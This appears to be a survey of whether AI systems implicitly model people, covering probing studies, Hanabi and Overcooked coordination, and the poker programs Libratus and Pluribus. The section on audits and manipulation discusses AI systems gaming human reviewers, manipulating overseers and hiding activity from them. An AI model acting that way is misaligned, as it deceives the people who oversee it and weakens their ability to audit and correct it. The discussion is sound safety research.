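# Implicit human models in AI systems: evidence from poker, Diplomacy, driving and recommendation

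## What it means to model people without being designed to

Many AI systems learn alongside people or from data that people produce. A chess program can study millions of human games, a self-driving car shares the road with human drivers, and a film recommender learns almost entirely from what its users click on. Engineers sometimes build a component into such a system to predict what people will do, but often they train it only to win the game or keep the viewer watching. The question is whether a system trained this way ends up modelling people anyway.

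The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) defines a model of an agent as a function that takes in part of the history of an interaction and returns a prediction about the agent, such as its next action, its current goal or whether it tends to be aggressive. An agent is any person or program that chooses actions. A human model is information inside a system that lets it predict or respond to how people in particular behave, and it need not take the form of a function with labelled inputs and outputs.

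A model of other agents is explicit when designers build it in, as a component or a training target meant to predict those agents. It is implicit when the system picks up the information as a by-product of training for something else. A model can also be absent, since a system may do well among people while holding no information about them. Albrecht and Stone also count some deliberate designs as implicit. One example is a program that holds several ready-made strategies, each suited to one type of opponent, and moves towards whichever is doing best. The program outputs no prediction of what its opponent will do, but its choice of strategy implies one. They note that explicit models are easier to inspect. An implicit model has no labelled part to examine, so finding one takes indirect evidence.

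A human model also differs from a generic agent model, which is information about how goal-seeking agents of any kind behave. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example. The researchers trained a small neural network with a memory to play a version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen and deliver soups. They rewarded the network for cooking but not for describing its partner. Partners differed in how fast they were at preparing ingredients and at serving, and the network could choose which job its partner did. After training, it tended to give new partners the job they were faster at, and the researchers could read the partners' speeds from its memory. The network had an implicit model of its partners, but they were artificially slowed neural networks, so there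 was nothing about people for it to learn.

### Training methods and kinds of game

Self-play is one of the two training methods that matter most here. In self-play, the other agents are copies of the learner. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) describes it as training under one joint policy that controls every player, where a policy is the rule an agent uses to turn what it observes into an action. No person takes part, so anything the learner finds out about other agents comes from versions of itself.

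Behavioural cloning is at the other extreme. Engineers record people acting and use supervised learning to train a policy to reproduce the recorded action in each situation. A clone contains information about human behaviour, and when engineers use it to stand in for a human partner, it is an explicit model. The case is less clear when the clone is the finished player, because engineers trained it to act like a person, and any ability to anticipate the people around it is a by-product.

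Whether a system trained without people can succeed among them depends heavily on the payoffs. In a two-player zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss. Write u(p, q) for the first player's expected payoff when that player uses strategy p and the opponent uses q. Every finite game of this sort has a strategy p* and a value v such that

u(p*, q) ≥ v for every q.

Here p* is an equilibrium strategy, and v is the most that the first player can guarantee. The inequality holds against any opponent, so designers can build maximally capable agents for such games without taking the other player into account, as *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes. Two-player poker is such a game. But p* does not win as much as possible from a weak opponent, and information about the opponent helps a player do that.

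A human's mistakes help a program that is competing with them but hurt it when the two share a payoff, especially if the program's plan made no allowance for mistakes. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two toy games. In the competitive game, the program plans for the worst and picks a branch that guarantees at least 3 points. The human makes a mistake, and the program gets 7. In the cooperative game, the program aims for the best joint outcome, worth 8, but the human makes a mistake and the pair gets 1, the worst possible result.

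Players who share payoffs also develop conventions, which are ways of coordinating that work only if the others follow them too. Carroll and colleagues mention agents trained together on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The agents came to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to signal that the newest card was playable. This works between two such agents, but no human partner would guess what the hint meant.

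Many real situations fall between pure conflict and pure cooperation. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) calls games mixed-motive when the players' interests sometimes align and sometimes clash. Driving is an example, since every driver wants to avoid a crash and most would like to go first. According to *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), self-play in driving may settle on effective but "alien" strategies that human partners cannot work with. If a system ever needs a human model, rather than just happening to have one, that need is most likely to arise in cooperative or mixed-motive settings.

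### Four tests

Four kinds of evidence, described below in order of strength, could support the claim that a particular system models people.

The weakest evidence is that a system behaves as if it anticipated people, as when a car slows down before a pedestrian has stepped off the kerb. Such behaviour is usually what first raises suspicion, but a fixed habit that happens to suit people looks the same from outside. The people may also be doing all the anticipating. Carroll and colleagues saw this in their Overcooked experiments. In a cramped kitchen, agents trained without human data always carried the soup to the counter by the same route, even with a human standing in the way. The humans worked this out and kept clear. Someone watching late in such a game might have seen smooth teamwork, even though only the human was modelling their partner.

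Researchers can instead examine the system's internals with a linear probe. They record a network's activations, the numbers its layers produce as it runs, and label each recording with a fact of interest. They then train a simple classifier to predict the label from the activations. If h is the list of activations and W is a table of learned weights, the probe computes softmax(Wh), which converts weighted sums of the activations into probabilities. A classifier this simple can compute little on its own, so a high score suggests that the network already represented the fact in a readable form.

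In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained small language models to predict the next character in the records of 16 million human chess games. The models' input was the moves, yet a probe on the larger model could distinguish players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

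That second number matters as much as the first, and choosing it well is tricky. Strictly speaking, a network's activations can never hold more information about the players than the moves do, because processing an input cannot add information to it. So a probe that finds something "beyond the raw input" can only mean one that beats a comparably simple reading of the input. *Conditional probing* (2021) sets out one way to measure this: train one probe on the baseline alone and another on the baseline plus the activations, and count only the gain. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, adds an upper reference point and reports

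(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor),

where the floor is what simple features of the input already predict and the ceiling is what the full input could predict at best.

A probe can score highly by picking up information that is already obvious in the text. Garg re-examined well-known probes that read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of the chatbot Llama-2-Chat with 94 to 98% accuracy. A classifier that only counted short runs of text in the conversation, with no access to the network, reached 92 to 98%, and all of the published scores lay within its margin of error. The conversations came from role-played users whose lines were meant to reveal the attribute, so they cannot settle whether the chatbot represents its users. Karvonen's 69.3% is a weak baseline by this standard. A classifier trained directly on the text of the moves might well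 beat it, though perhaps not by enough to close a gap of 21 points.

A failed probe does not prove that a network lacks the information. In the board game Othello, a linear probe that classified each square as black, white or empty from a network's internal state scored 74%, below the 80% baseline. When researchers relabelled the squares as mine, theirs or empty, a linear probe scored 99% against a baseline of 81%. The network did represent the board, but in a format the first probe could not read. Even when a probe succeeds, the information it finds may have no effect on what the network does.

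An intervention checks for use. Researchers change an activation during a run and watch whether the output changes to match. Karvonen averaged the activations over 2,000 games by strong players, did the same for 2,000 games by weak ones, and took the difference as a "skill vector" d. (Another version came from the probe's own weights.) The intervention replaces an activation x by x + αd, where α sets the strength. The larger model then played thousands of games against the chess engine Stockfish at its lowest level:

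| Starting position | No change | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard board | 69.6% wins | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| Board after 20 random moves | 16.7% wins | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The falls are weaker evidence because most ways of tampering with a network make it play worse, although Karvonen did check that over 98% of its moves stayed legal. The jump from 16.7% to 43.2% is harder to explain that way. Karvonen suggests that after 20 random moves the game looks like the work of weak players, so the network predicts weak moves, and the added vector overrides its estimate of their skill.

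Interventions can affect more than their target. When Karvonen deleted one pawn from the network's internal board, the pawns around it also became less distinct. A more fundamental limit is that interventions can show that the network uses the information, but not that the information is about people. Every game in the training data was played by humans, but a network trained on games between chess engines of mixed strength might have developed much the same vector.

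Researchers can test whether a system has learned something specific to humans by comparing how well it does when paired with people and with non-human agents of equal skill. A generic agent model should help about equally with both, so doing better with people would suggest that the system has learned something specific to them.

Human and program partners are likely to differ. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) calculated how often a played card in Hanabi should fail if players took hints only literally, then subtracted the actual failure rate. Pairs of humans failed 26.2 percentage points less often than predicted, while simulated pairs of rule-based programs failed 0.6 points more often. People were evidently learning something from each other's choices that those programs were not. The failure rate also depended on who gave the hints. When people played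 with three different programs, they took similar literal risks with each (38 to 41%), but their failure rate ranged from 14.4% with one to 34.4% with another. The two programs that suited people better chose their hints by reasoning about intent. A score earned with other programs may therefore measure compatibility with programs rather than with people.

Fukushima and colleagues found a gap of 21.7 points among learned agents trained to read several levels of meaning into past actions, so such a gap isn't unique to humans. Their human games also came from a website whose community publishes its own conventions, so a program that did well with those players might have matched those conventions and little else about people.

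Carroll and colleagues ran something close to this comparison. They trained one agent alongside a behavioural clone of human Overcooked players, trained others only with artificial agents, and paired each with some of 60 recruited people. The clone-trained agent scored higher in three of the five kitchens and about the same in the other two. But a clone behaves more erratically than a self-play partner, and practice with an erratic partner might make an agent more robust whether or not the clone resembles a human. The researchers thought this unlikely, since other agents that should have been robust also struggled, but they left the possibility open. People also learn an agent's habits as they play, which raises the scores of agents that have no human model. Skill is hard to match too, because a pair that includes a slow human will score lower than two fast programs, however well the program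 models its partner. And where payoffs are zero-sum, a system could have a detailed human model and show no advantage.

### Audits, manipulation and leaks

The safety case for caring about implicit human models comes largely from *Thoughts on Human Models* by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant (2019). They discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems with broad abilities at or above the human level. They use "human models" to mean mainly models of what people approve of, along with models that imitate other parts of human thinking or behaviour. Two of their worries apply equally to implicit and explicit models.

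Human models make audits less independent. Suppose an AGI designs a city's transit system, and human reviewers have to decide whether to build it based on sensible-looking plans and supporting arguments. If the system knows a lot about transit and little about people, a design that looks good probably is good. If it also models what reviewers find convincing, some of its effort may have gone into making the design look good, and the reviewers are applying a standard it could predict. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who has studied past exam papers instead of the subject. Removing the human model does not entirely remove the problem, because engineers who keep rejecting and repairing systems that look bad are selecting for ones that look good. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that this pressure is weaker because it acts between versions of the system, not inside it.

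Their other worry is manipulation, because "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space", so a modest bug could turn modelling into manipulation. A system with a good psychological model of its overseers would also find it much easier to hide its activity from them or win them over. By 2021, Garrabrant had become most concerned that the two would look alike to an observer. He thought people might one day be able to tell whether a system is thinking about physics or about humans, but saw little hope of telling benign thoughts about humans from manipulative ones.

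If so, the safest course would be to keep human models out, but Kumar and Garrabrant concede that this is difficult. Systems without human models may be less useful. More importantly, tasks themselves contain information about people. A transit system is for people, so its specification includes facts about them, and even abstract puzzles contain traces of their designers. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest choosing training environments that contain less of this information. They expect an AI trained in a procedurally generated virtual world, one that an algorithm builds from rules, to be significantly less likely to develop human models than an AI trained on human text and video.

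Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, disagreed with Garrabrant in 2021, arguing that the amount of human modelling in a system depends primarily on its task and much less on where its training feedback comes from. He expected a physics system to model people little even if people grade its answers, and a marketing system to model them a lot however it learned. He accepted that a system gets more information about people if they grade its reasoning as well as its results, perhaps ten times as much for a physics system (he admitted to making the number up) but hardly any more for a marketing one. He also doubted that a very capable system with goals of its own would stay ignorant of people, since it would have reason to learn about the humans around it.

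Garrabrant wanted a way to check, and reached for mutual information. For two uncertain quantities X and Y this is

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y),

the drop in uncertainty about X that comes from learning Y. Applied loosely, it asks how much the inside of a system reveals about people. Garrabrant did not offer it as a finished measure. It is intractable to compute for real systems, and he thought that the concept actually needed might not exist yet. A sensible version would also have to leave out whatever physics and other background facts already explain, which is much like subtracting the floor from a probe score.

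Existing systems can test these claims. Kumar and Garrabrant's suggestion is about the training environment, and Shah's claim is about the task. The two are compatible, since Shah was contrasting the task with feedback, but they imply different results for a system that learns without human data to do a job among people. Such a system should contain little that is specific to humans if the environment matters more, but a good deal if the task matters more, unless it does the job badly.

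A result from Mon-Williams and colleagues suggests that the task influences how much an AI system models other agents in general, though it doesn't show this for people. They trained a second version of their cook with the same range of partners but did not let it choose the partner's job, so it had much less use for what it could learn about them. Probes recovered much less about the partners' speeds from this cook's memory than from the original's, and less even than from a cook that had trained with only one partner.

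## Poker programs that beat professionals without modelling them

Skilled poker players notice which opponents bluff too much or fold under pressure, and they adjust. The first programs to beat top professionals at no-limit poker did almost none of this. Libratus won at the two-player game in 2017, and Pluribus won at six-player tables in 2019. Both learned from the rules of the game by self-play, without records of human games, so their training came close to Kumar and Garrabrant's suggestion of an environment that contains little information about people.

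Both programs play no-limit Texas hold'em. Each player holds two private cards, the dealer reveals up to five shared cards over four rounds of betting, and players may bet any amount up to everything they have. Researchers measure win rates in thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand.

### Why an equilibrium strategy does not lose

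The guarantee that u(p*, q) ≥ v for every q follows from the definition of equilibrium. If p* and q* form an equilibrium, the second player cannot gain by switching from q* to some other q. In a zero-sum game, the first player loses only what the second player gains, so the switch cannot hurt the first player, and u(p*, q) ≥ u(p*, q*) = v. The argument uses no facts about q. One seat in two-player poker has an advantage, but the players swap seats after every hand, so the values of the two seats cancel. A player who uses equilibrium strategies in both seats therefore at least breaks even on average, but can still lose over a single evening because of bad cards.

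In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to throw each option a third of the time. Every opponent then ties on average, even one who always throws rock. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) explains that poker is different because players can make many mistakes that lose money to the equilibrium strategy. A program playing that strategy profits from these mistakes without having to detect them, though less than a strategy tailored to the opponent would.

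Brown and Sandholm suggest that the guarantee also matters in practice. Programs beat top players at the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft 2, but people learned to beat the programs after more practice. Those games are also two-sided and zero-sum, but the training methods were not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

### Finding the strategy by regret

Libratus and Pluribus both build on a simple learning rule called regret matching. Suppose two copies of a program, A and B, play rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. For each throw a, copy A keeps a running total R(a), called its regret, of how much better that throw would have done than A's strategy at the time. When B throws b, A updates each total:

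R(a) ← R(a) + u(a, b) − Σ σ(a′) u(a′, b).

Here σ(a′) is the probability that A currently gives to throw a′, so the sum is what A's strategy earns on average against b. For the next round, A sets its probabilities in proportion to the positive regrets, or makes them equal if no regret is positive. B does the same with its own totals. One possible run starts like this, with each triple in the order rock, paper, scissors:

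| Round | A's probabilities | A throws | B throws | A's regrets afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | rock | scissors | 1, −1, 0 |
| 2 | 1, 0, 0 | rock | paper | 1, 0, 2 |
| 3 | 1/3, 0, 2/3 | scissors | paper | −1/3, −1/3, 8/3 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 1 | scissors | rock | 2/3, 5/3, 8/3 |

In round 1, rock would have won, paper would have lost and scissors would have tied, while A's equal mixture earned 0 on average. Only rock has positive regret, so A throws rock for certain in round 2. B has also updated and now throws paper, so A loses. A's regrets for paper and scissors rise by 1 and 2, because those throws would have scored 0 and 1 instead of −1. After round 4, A's next probabilities are 2/15, 5/15 and 8/15.

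A's strategy keeps swinging like this, but its average over all rounds gradually approaches equal thirds. After four rounds the average is still far off, at 42% rock, 8% paper and 50% scissors. The average converges because regret matching drives average regret, the total divided by the number of rounds, towards zero.

To see why that is enough, let p̄ and q̄ be the average strategies of copies A and B, and let ū be A's average payoff, ignoring the noise from random throws. Suppose each copy's average regret is at most ε. Then no throw earns A more than ū + ε against q̄, and p̄ earns A at least ū − ε against any throw by B. Some throw must earn A at least v against q̄, so ū ≥ v − ε. Therefore p̄ guarantees A at least v − 2ε. The proof holds only if A's gains equal B's losses, because both regret bounds use the same ū.

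Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) extends the rule to games with hidden cards and many decisions. It keeps a separate set of regrets for each situation a player can distinguish, based in poker on the player's own cards, the shared cards and the betting so far. Both programs use a version that learns from simulated hands. After each hand, the algorithm reviews one player's decisions and calculates what every alternative would have earned against the other copies' current strategies. It can do this because it controls all the players. Situations count for more if the random draws of the cards and the other copies' actions make them common. The player's own choices don't affect this weighting, because the algorithm tries them all.

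This arithmetic can produce bluffing without any information about how people behave under pressure. If a copy bets only with strong cards, the other copies build up regret for calling and learn to fold. Betting with weak cards then becomes profitable, so the first copy's regret for not bluffing grows.

### Libratus and its overnight repairs

Two-player no-limit hold'em has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, far too many for a table of regrets. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2018) describes how Libratus first solved a smaller version of the game, which treated similar hands as identical and allowed only certain bet sizes. This produced a rough strategy for the whole game, called the blueprint. From the third betting round onwards, Libratus solved the rest of the hand again in finer detail during play. The designers used no human data, though they based most of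 the allowed bet sizes on those used by earlier poker programs.

In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four specialists in two-player poker: Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou. The four split a $200,000 prize pool partly according to their results. Libratus beat each of them and won by 147 milli-big-blinds (mbb) per hand overall, or about 17,600 big blinds in total. Brown and Sandholm report a p-value of 0.0002, which implies a standard error of roughly 40 mbb per hand. That calculation treats the hands as independent, which isn't quite right because both sides adapted during the match.

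Libratus had beaten the strongest earlier program, Baby Tartanian8, by only 63 ± 28 mbb per hand. Libratus's larger margin against the professionals probably came from bigger mistakes by the humans, not from a human model. The same research group had built Baby Tartanian8 with much the same method, so it probably had fewer weaknesses that Libratus could profit from.

Libratus did store one thing about its human opponents, which was the first-round bet sizes they used most. In the first two betting rounds it usually played from the blueprint, and it rounded an unfamiliar bet to the nearest size it had a response for. This rounding left weaknesses that the professionals could look for. Each day, a module called the self-improver pooled the four professionals' first-round bets and picked three sizes that were both common and far from any size in the blueprint. It computed responses to them overnight,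 and by morning Libratus could add the responses that had nearly converged.

Brown and Sandholm (2017) describe this module as improving the blueprint "based on opponent behavior" in *Libratus*, a short summary for a conference demonstration. In the full paper they say that "to a first approximation" Libratus did not exploit its opponents. Both descriptions are fair. The bet counts recorded what the professionals did, and choosing which gaps to repair amounted to forecasting that they would do it again. But the program used the counts only to choose where to direct its computing time. It calculated the repairs as equilibrium play for both players, without data on which cards the professionals held when they made the bet or how they would continue. Brown and Sandholm call the repairs universal because they work against any opponent.

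When Libratus computed a response to a new bet size, it normally included a standard alternative bet, so that the solution did not assume the opponent would choose the new size. One variant omitted the alternative. Brown and Sandholm concede that this variant could be seen as exploitative, and Libratus used it only if an opponent chose the new size most of the time.

Libratus therefore had a human model only in a very limited sense. The model was explicit, since the designers built the counter, but it was hardly specific to humans, because the same counter would have worked on a program's bets. It is unclear whether Libratus needed it. Libratus played its only match against top professionals with the module running, so nobody knows how much of the 147 mbb came from the repairs.

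### Pluribus and its imaginary opponents

Pluribus had no module for modelling its opponents. It played a fixed strategy, had no information about who its opponents were, and carried nothing over from one hand to the next. Its blueprint took eight days to compute on one server and cost about $144 in rented computing time.

Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus in two formats. In one, it played against five professionals at a time, from a pool of 13 who had each won at least $1 million at poker. In the other, Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias each played alone against five copies of the program.

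| Format | Hands | Pluribus's win rate (mbb per hand) | Standard error | One-tailed p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five humans, one Pluribus | 10,000 | 48 | 25 | 0.028 |
| One human, five copies of Pluribus | 10,000 | 32 | 15 | 0.014 |

These figures come after a statistical correction that removes much of the luck. A two-sided 95% interval for the first result would run from about −1 to 97 mbb, so that result is less certain than its size suggests. But the program won in both experiments, and together they make luck an unlikely explanation. According to Facebook AI, where Brown worked on the project, the first win rate would be about $5 a hand, or $1,000 an hour, if each chip were worth a dollar.

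The professionals could track one another's habits and those of Pluribus, which could not track theirs. They kept the same aliases throughout the first experiment, and the researchers did not disguise which player was Pluribus. The program's results stayed fairly steady over the 12 days, which Brown and Sandholm take as a sign that the humans found no exploitable weakness.

Pluribus still needed assumptions about the other players. It refined its strategy by searching ahead during play, and the search had to start from an estimate of everyone's hidden cards. According to the *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019), Pluribus began with equal probabilities for each player's 1,326 possible pairs of cards, then updated them by Bayes' rule as the betting went on. The update multiplies the probability of each pair by the chance that a player holding it would have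 acted as that player did, then rescales the results to sum to one. Pluribus calculated that chance from its own strategy.

Suppose the strategy raises 90% of the time with a pair of aces and 5% of the time with a seven and a two. When an opponent raises, Pluribus therefore multiplies the odds of aces against seven-two by 18. If that opponent raises with every hand, the estimate is wrong, and Pluribus will make the same error the next time they play.

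Brown and Sandholm call this kind of search "unsafe" because an opponent who plays differently can take advantage of the assumption. In tests on three smaller versions of poker, an unsafe method made the strategy much harder to exploit in two, but in the third it raised the amount a worst-case opponent could win from 41 to 397 mbb per hand. Libratus mostly used a safer method. When it re-solved the rest of a hand, it let the imagined opponent choose, for every possible hand, between playing on and taking the payoff implied by the blueprint, so the new strategy had to hold up whatever the opponent held. Pluribus kept the unsafe approach because it was faster and usually did better in practice. To reduce the risk, it restarted each search from the beginning of the betting round and allowed for opponents having changed strategy since then.

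Pluribus also made an assumption about the rest of the hand. Early in a hand, it could not search to the end, so it had to estimate the value of each point where the search stopped. Rock-paper-scissors shows why this is difficult. If one player chooses first, in secret, and searches one move ahead on the assumption that the other will throw each option a third of the time, every choice looks worth 0. The search might then settle on always throwing rock, which loses to an opponent who switches to paper.

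Pluribus dealt with this by letting every remaining player, itself included, choose among four ways of playing the rest of the hand: the blueprint, and three versions of it that leaned towards folding, calling or raising. Each version multiplied the blueprint's probability of that action by 5, then rescaled all the probabilities. If the blueprint folds 20% of the time, calls 50% and raises 30%, the folding version folds 56%, calls 28% and raises 17%. The search algorithm picked whichever option, or mixture of options, won each player the most. A strategy that did well only against the blueprint would then score badly, because the imagined opponents could switch to another option.

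By Albrecht and Stone's definition, Pluribus did model its opponents, since it had a function that predicted actions from the history of a hand. But this was a generic agent model, and Pluribus would have made the same assumptions at a table of programs. The blueprint came from self-play, nobody fitted the factor of 5 to human games, and the imagined players chose by payoff. The leanings were meant to stop the search from relying on one fixed reply, though they may sound like human temperaments.

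### Why it worked with six players

With three or more players, the argument for the guarantee fails because an opponent's change of strategy may hurt the first player without helping that opponent, since the money can go to someone else. MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, give a small example. Two players can attack each other or a third player, who can defend or relax. It is an equilibrium for the two to attack each other while the third relaxes, because neither would gain by attacking the third alone. If both attack the third at once, they both profit and the third loses heavily despite having played an equilibrium strategy.

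Players may also settle on different equilibria. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with a game in which players choose points on a ring and want to be as far from one another as possible. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, but if each player independently picks a spacing and takes a place in it, the players will probably not end up evenly spaced. CFR's average strategy also need not approach an equilibrium when there are more than two players. Brown and Sandholm therefore aimed to beat strong humans consistently, whether or not the strategy was an equilibrium.

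The most developed explanation for why this worked comes from MacQueen and Wright. Some multiplayer games break down into separate two-player games, one for each pair of players, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. If a game is close to this form, and equilibrium play in the whole game is also close to equilibrium in each pair, then a strategy from self-play keeps most of its value against new opponents. They measure the first kind of closeness by δ, the largest error in the payoffs, and the second by γ, the most that a player could gain by deviating in any one pair. With n players, a self-play strategy then earns at most

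(n − 1)γ + 2δ

less against new opponents than it did in training.

Texas hold'em is too large to check, so MacQueen and Wright used three-player Leduc poker, which has eight cards and two betting rounds. Among strategies that a variant of CFR learned from different random starts, δ averaged 0.009 and γ averaged 0.004. These values put the bound on losses at about 0.026 in the game's payoff units, and the actual losses were smaller. Both δ and γ were much higher in a toy version of Hanabi, where self-play strategies depend on private conventions.

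The new opponents in that test were other products of self-play. MacQueen and Wright conjecture that professionals also play in a part of hold'em where the game nearly breaks down into separate games between pairs of players. If they are right, Pluribus could do without a human model partly because good human players already behaved enough like the opponents it had trained with. Self-play led Pluribus to give up "limping", or entering a hand by just matching the big blind, which professionals also consider a mistake from nearly every seat. But it opened a betting round after calling in the previous one far more often than they do. The conjecture doesn't require Pluribus and professionals to agree on every bet, so these comparisons neither confirm it nor rule it out.

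Features of poker may have helped. Good players fold most hands early, so many pots probably come down to two players, which is close to the case the theory covers. The researchers also told the professionals not to collude, which poker forbids anyway, so nobody was deliberately teaming up against Pluribus. The same kind of training can fail badly where players have more reason to work together. MacQueen and Wright mention a self-play program for the board game Diplomacy that did well against copies of itself but poorly against human-like agents.

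### Equilibrium play since Pluribus

Exact equilibria for multiplayer poker can still be computed only in tiny games. Ganzfried (2025), in *Quadratic Programming Approach for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, solved three-player Kuhn poker, in which each player gets one card from a four-card deck and there is one round of betting. With a fifth card added, the method had not finished after eight hours. Ganzfried (2026), in *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, knew of no exact algorithm that could solve the five-card game. On that game, CFR came close to equilibrium within a few hundred rounds of training and then got significantly worse. A newer method that directly reduces the players' incentives to deviate was slower at first but kept improving. Pluribus evidently succeeded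 without anyone being able to compute an equilibrium for its game.

Research has also begun to fill the gap in the theory of search. Li and Huang (2026), in *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games*, proved the first safety result for solving part of a game again with three or more independent players. They measure the weakness of a set of strategies by its gap, the most that any one player could gain by deviating. For poker without a house fee, their theorem gives

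new gap ≤ old gap + A + M + ε.

A is the extra payoff that the searching player could have won in this part of the game but the blueprint missed. M is the total that opponents could gain, beyond their payoff under the blueprint, if each responded as well as possible to the new strategy. ε is how far the new strategy falls short of the best reply to the blueprint. A program can calculate all three after a search and keep its old strategy if their total is too high.

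Without this check, search often did harm. Li and Huang tested a method that weights the possible hands much as Pluribus does. They counted an update as harmful if it raised the gap by more than 0.02 of the opening stake. By that measure, 20% of updates were harmful in three-player Kuhn poker, 2% in three-player Leduc and 36% in six-player Kuhn. Their check caught every harmful update. These games are very small and some of the blueprints were deliberately poor, so the rates do not apply to Pluribus. But the results make it plausible that Pluribus had weaknesses that the professionals failed to find in 10,000 hands. The theorem also assumes that the search runs to the end of the game. Extending it to searches that stop early, as Pluribus's sometimes did, is still an open problem.

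In the two-player game, researchers now use equilibrium programs as a standard for measuring other players. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) cites a win of 194 ± 41 mbb per hand by the training company GTO Wizard's near-equilibrium program over Slumbot, which won the last annual computer poker competition in 2018. The same program beat the language model GPT-4 by 1,362 ± 256 mbb per hand. Language models have since improved at poker. *PokerSkill* (2026) describes one that was given written strategy rules, but no extra training or equilibrium solver, and performed within the range of solver-based systems against a leading benchmark program. But language models learn from human text, including a great deal of advice about how people play poker, so this success, unlike Pluribus's, cannot show that a program can win without human data.

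## Poker programs that learn how an opponent plays

Libratus and Pluribus profited from other players' mistakes without identifying those mistakes. A program that identifies a particular opponent's mistakes can adjust its play to exploit them. Rock-paper-scissors illustrates the potential gain and the risk.

Suppose an opponent throws rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The equilibrium strategy, which throws each a third of the time, breaks even on average. Always throwing paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, so it earns an average of 0.25 points a round. This is the best response, meaning the strategy that earns the most against this opponent. But if the opponent switches to always throwing scissors, paper loses every round. Always throwing paper therefore does better than the equilibrium strategy on average only if the chance of such a switch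 is below one in five, the point at which the expected gain (0.8 × 0.25) equals the expected loss (0.2 × 1).

In a fair game, a strategy's exploitability is the most that a worst-case opponent could win from it on average. Throwing each move a third of the time has an exploitability of 0, and always throwing paper has an exploitability of 1. Throwing paper two-thirds of the time and rock one-third earns 1/6 a round from the original opponent and has an exploitability of 1/3. That is two-thirds of what always throwing paper earns from that opponent, with a third of the exploitability. This mix is an example of a safe best response, which is the strategy that earns the most against the expected opponent while keeping its exploitability within a chosen limit.

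The example takes the opponent's habits as known. A poker program has to learn them, often without seeing the cards that the opponent held.

### Bayes' Bluff

*Bayes' Bluff* (Southey, Bowling and colleagues, 2012) describes a method, first presented in 2005, for building an explicit model of an opponent. The program plays two-player hold'em with fixed bet sizes. It starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each strategy the opponent might have, and updates it by Bayes' rule after every hand. Pluribus applied the same rule to hidden cards.

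Let β be one possible strategy. Write β(b | D, s) for the probability that a player using β takes action b when holding cards D in the public situation s, meaning the shared cards and the betting so far. If a hand reaches a showdown, where the players show their cards, then

P(hand | β) ∝ β(b₁ | D, s₁) × β(b₂ | D, s₂) × …

with one factor for each of the opponent's decisions. The luck of the deal and the program's own actions drop out because they are the same for every β. If either player folds, the program doesn't see D, so it adds up the same product over all the cards the opponent could have held:

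P(hand | β) ∝ Σ_D β(b₁ | D, s₁) × β(b₂ | D, s₂) × …

The sum over D loses a lot of information. Suppose that when the program bets, the opponent is equally likely to have a strong or a weak hand. Type A folds 80% of weak hands and no strong ones, while type B folds 40% of both. Each type folds 40% of the time overall, so a fold doesn't change the odds between them. If the opponent calls and then shows a weak hand, the probability of that outcome is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for type A and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 for type B, so the odds of type B triple.

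Southey and colleagues tried three ways for the program to choose how to play after updating its probabilities. The Bayesian best response maximises expected winnings averaged over every strategy the opponent might have. The second method plays the best response to the single most probable strategy. Thompson's response picks one strategy at random according to the probabilities and plays the best response to that, which makes the program explore more. Calculating exactly over all possible strategies is too slow for real play, so the program drew 1,000 strategies from the prior before each match and considered only those.

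The researchers tested all three in Leduc hold'em, a small game they had devised that uses six cards in its two-player form. Their prior for that game was broad and centred on equal chances of folding, calling and raising. Texas hold'em is so large that the same situation almost never occurs twice, so a program needs a prior that links situations. An expert supplied one with ten parameters. Five described the opponent's style, such as how often it bluffed compared with equilibrium play, and five described how the opponent thought the program played.

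Matches lasted 200 hands, because human opponents rarely play many more. Against opponents drawn from the Leduc prior, all three responses won more than an equilibrium strategy and more than Vexbot, an earlier program that modelled opponents by counting. Two of the three reached their full winning rate within ten hands. The researchers tried only Thompson's response in Texas hold'em, where it did about as well as Vexbot, with a small lead late in the match.

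Southey and colleagues acknowledge that drawing opponents from the program's own prior gives the program the best possible case. They also assumed that opponents never change their strategy, which they call unrealistic. Even so, the prior helped prevent a failure in which Vexbot modeled its opponent as always having a winning hand. Vexbot could then fold so often that it never saw the cards that would have corrected the model.

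### Models that never become accurate

Ganzfried (2025), in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, calls a method consistent if, over an endless match, its model always approaches the true strategy of an opponent who never changes it. The Bayesian best response with a fixed sample of strategies is not consistent, even in rock-paper-scissors.

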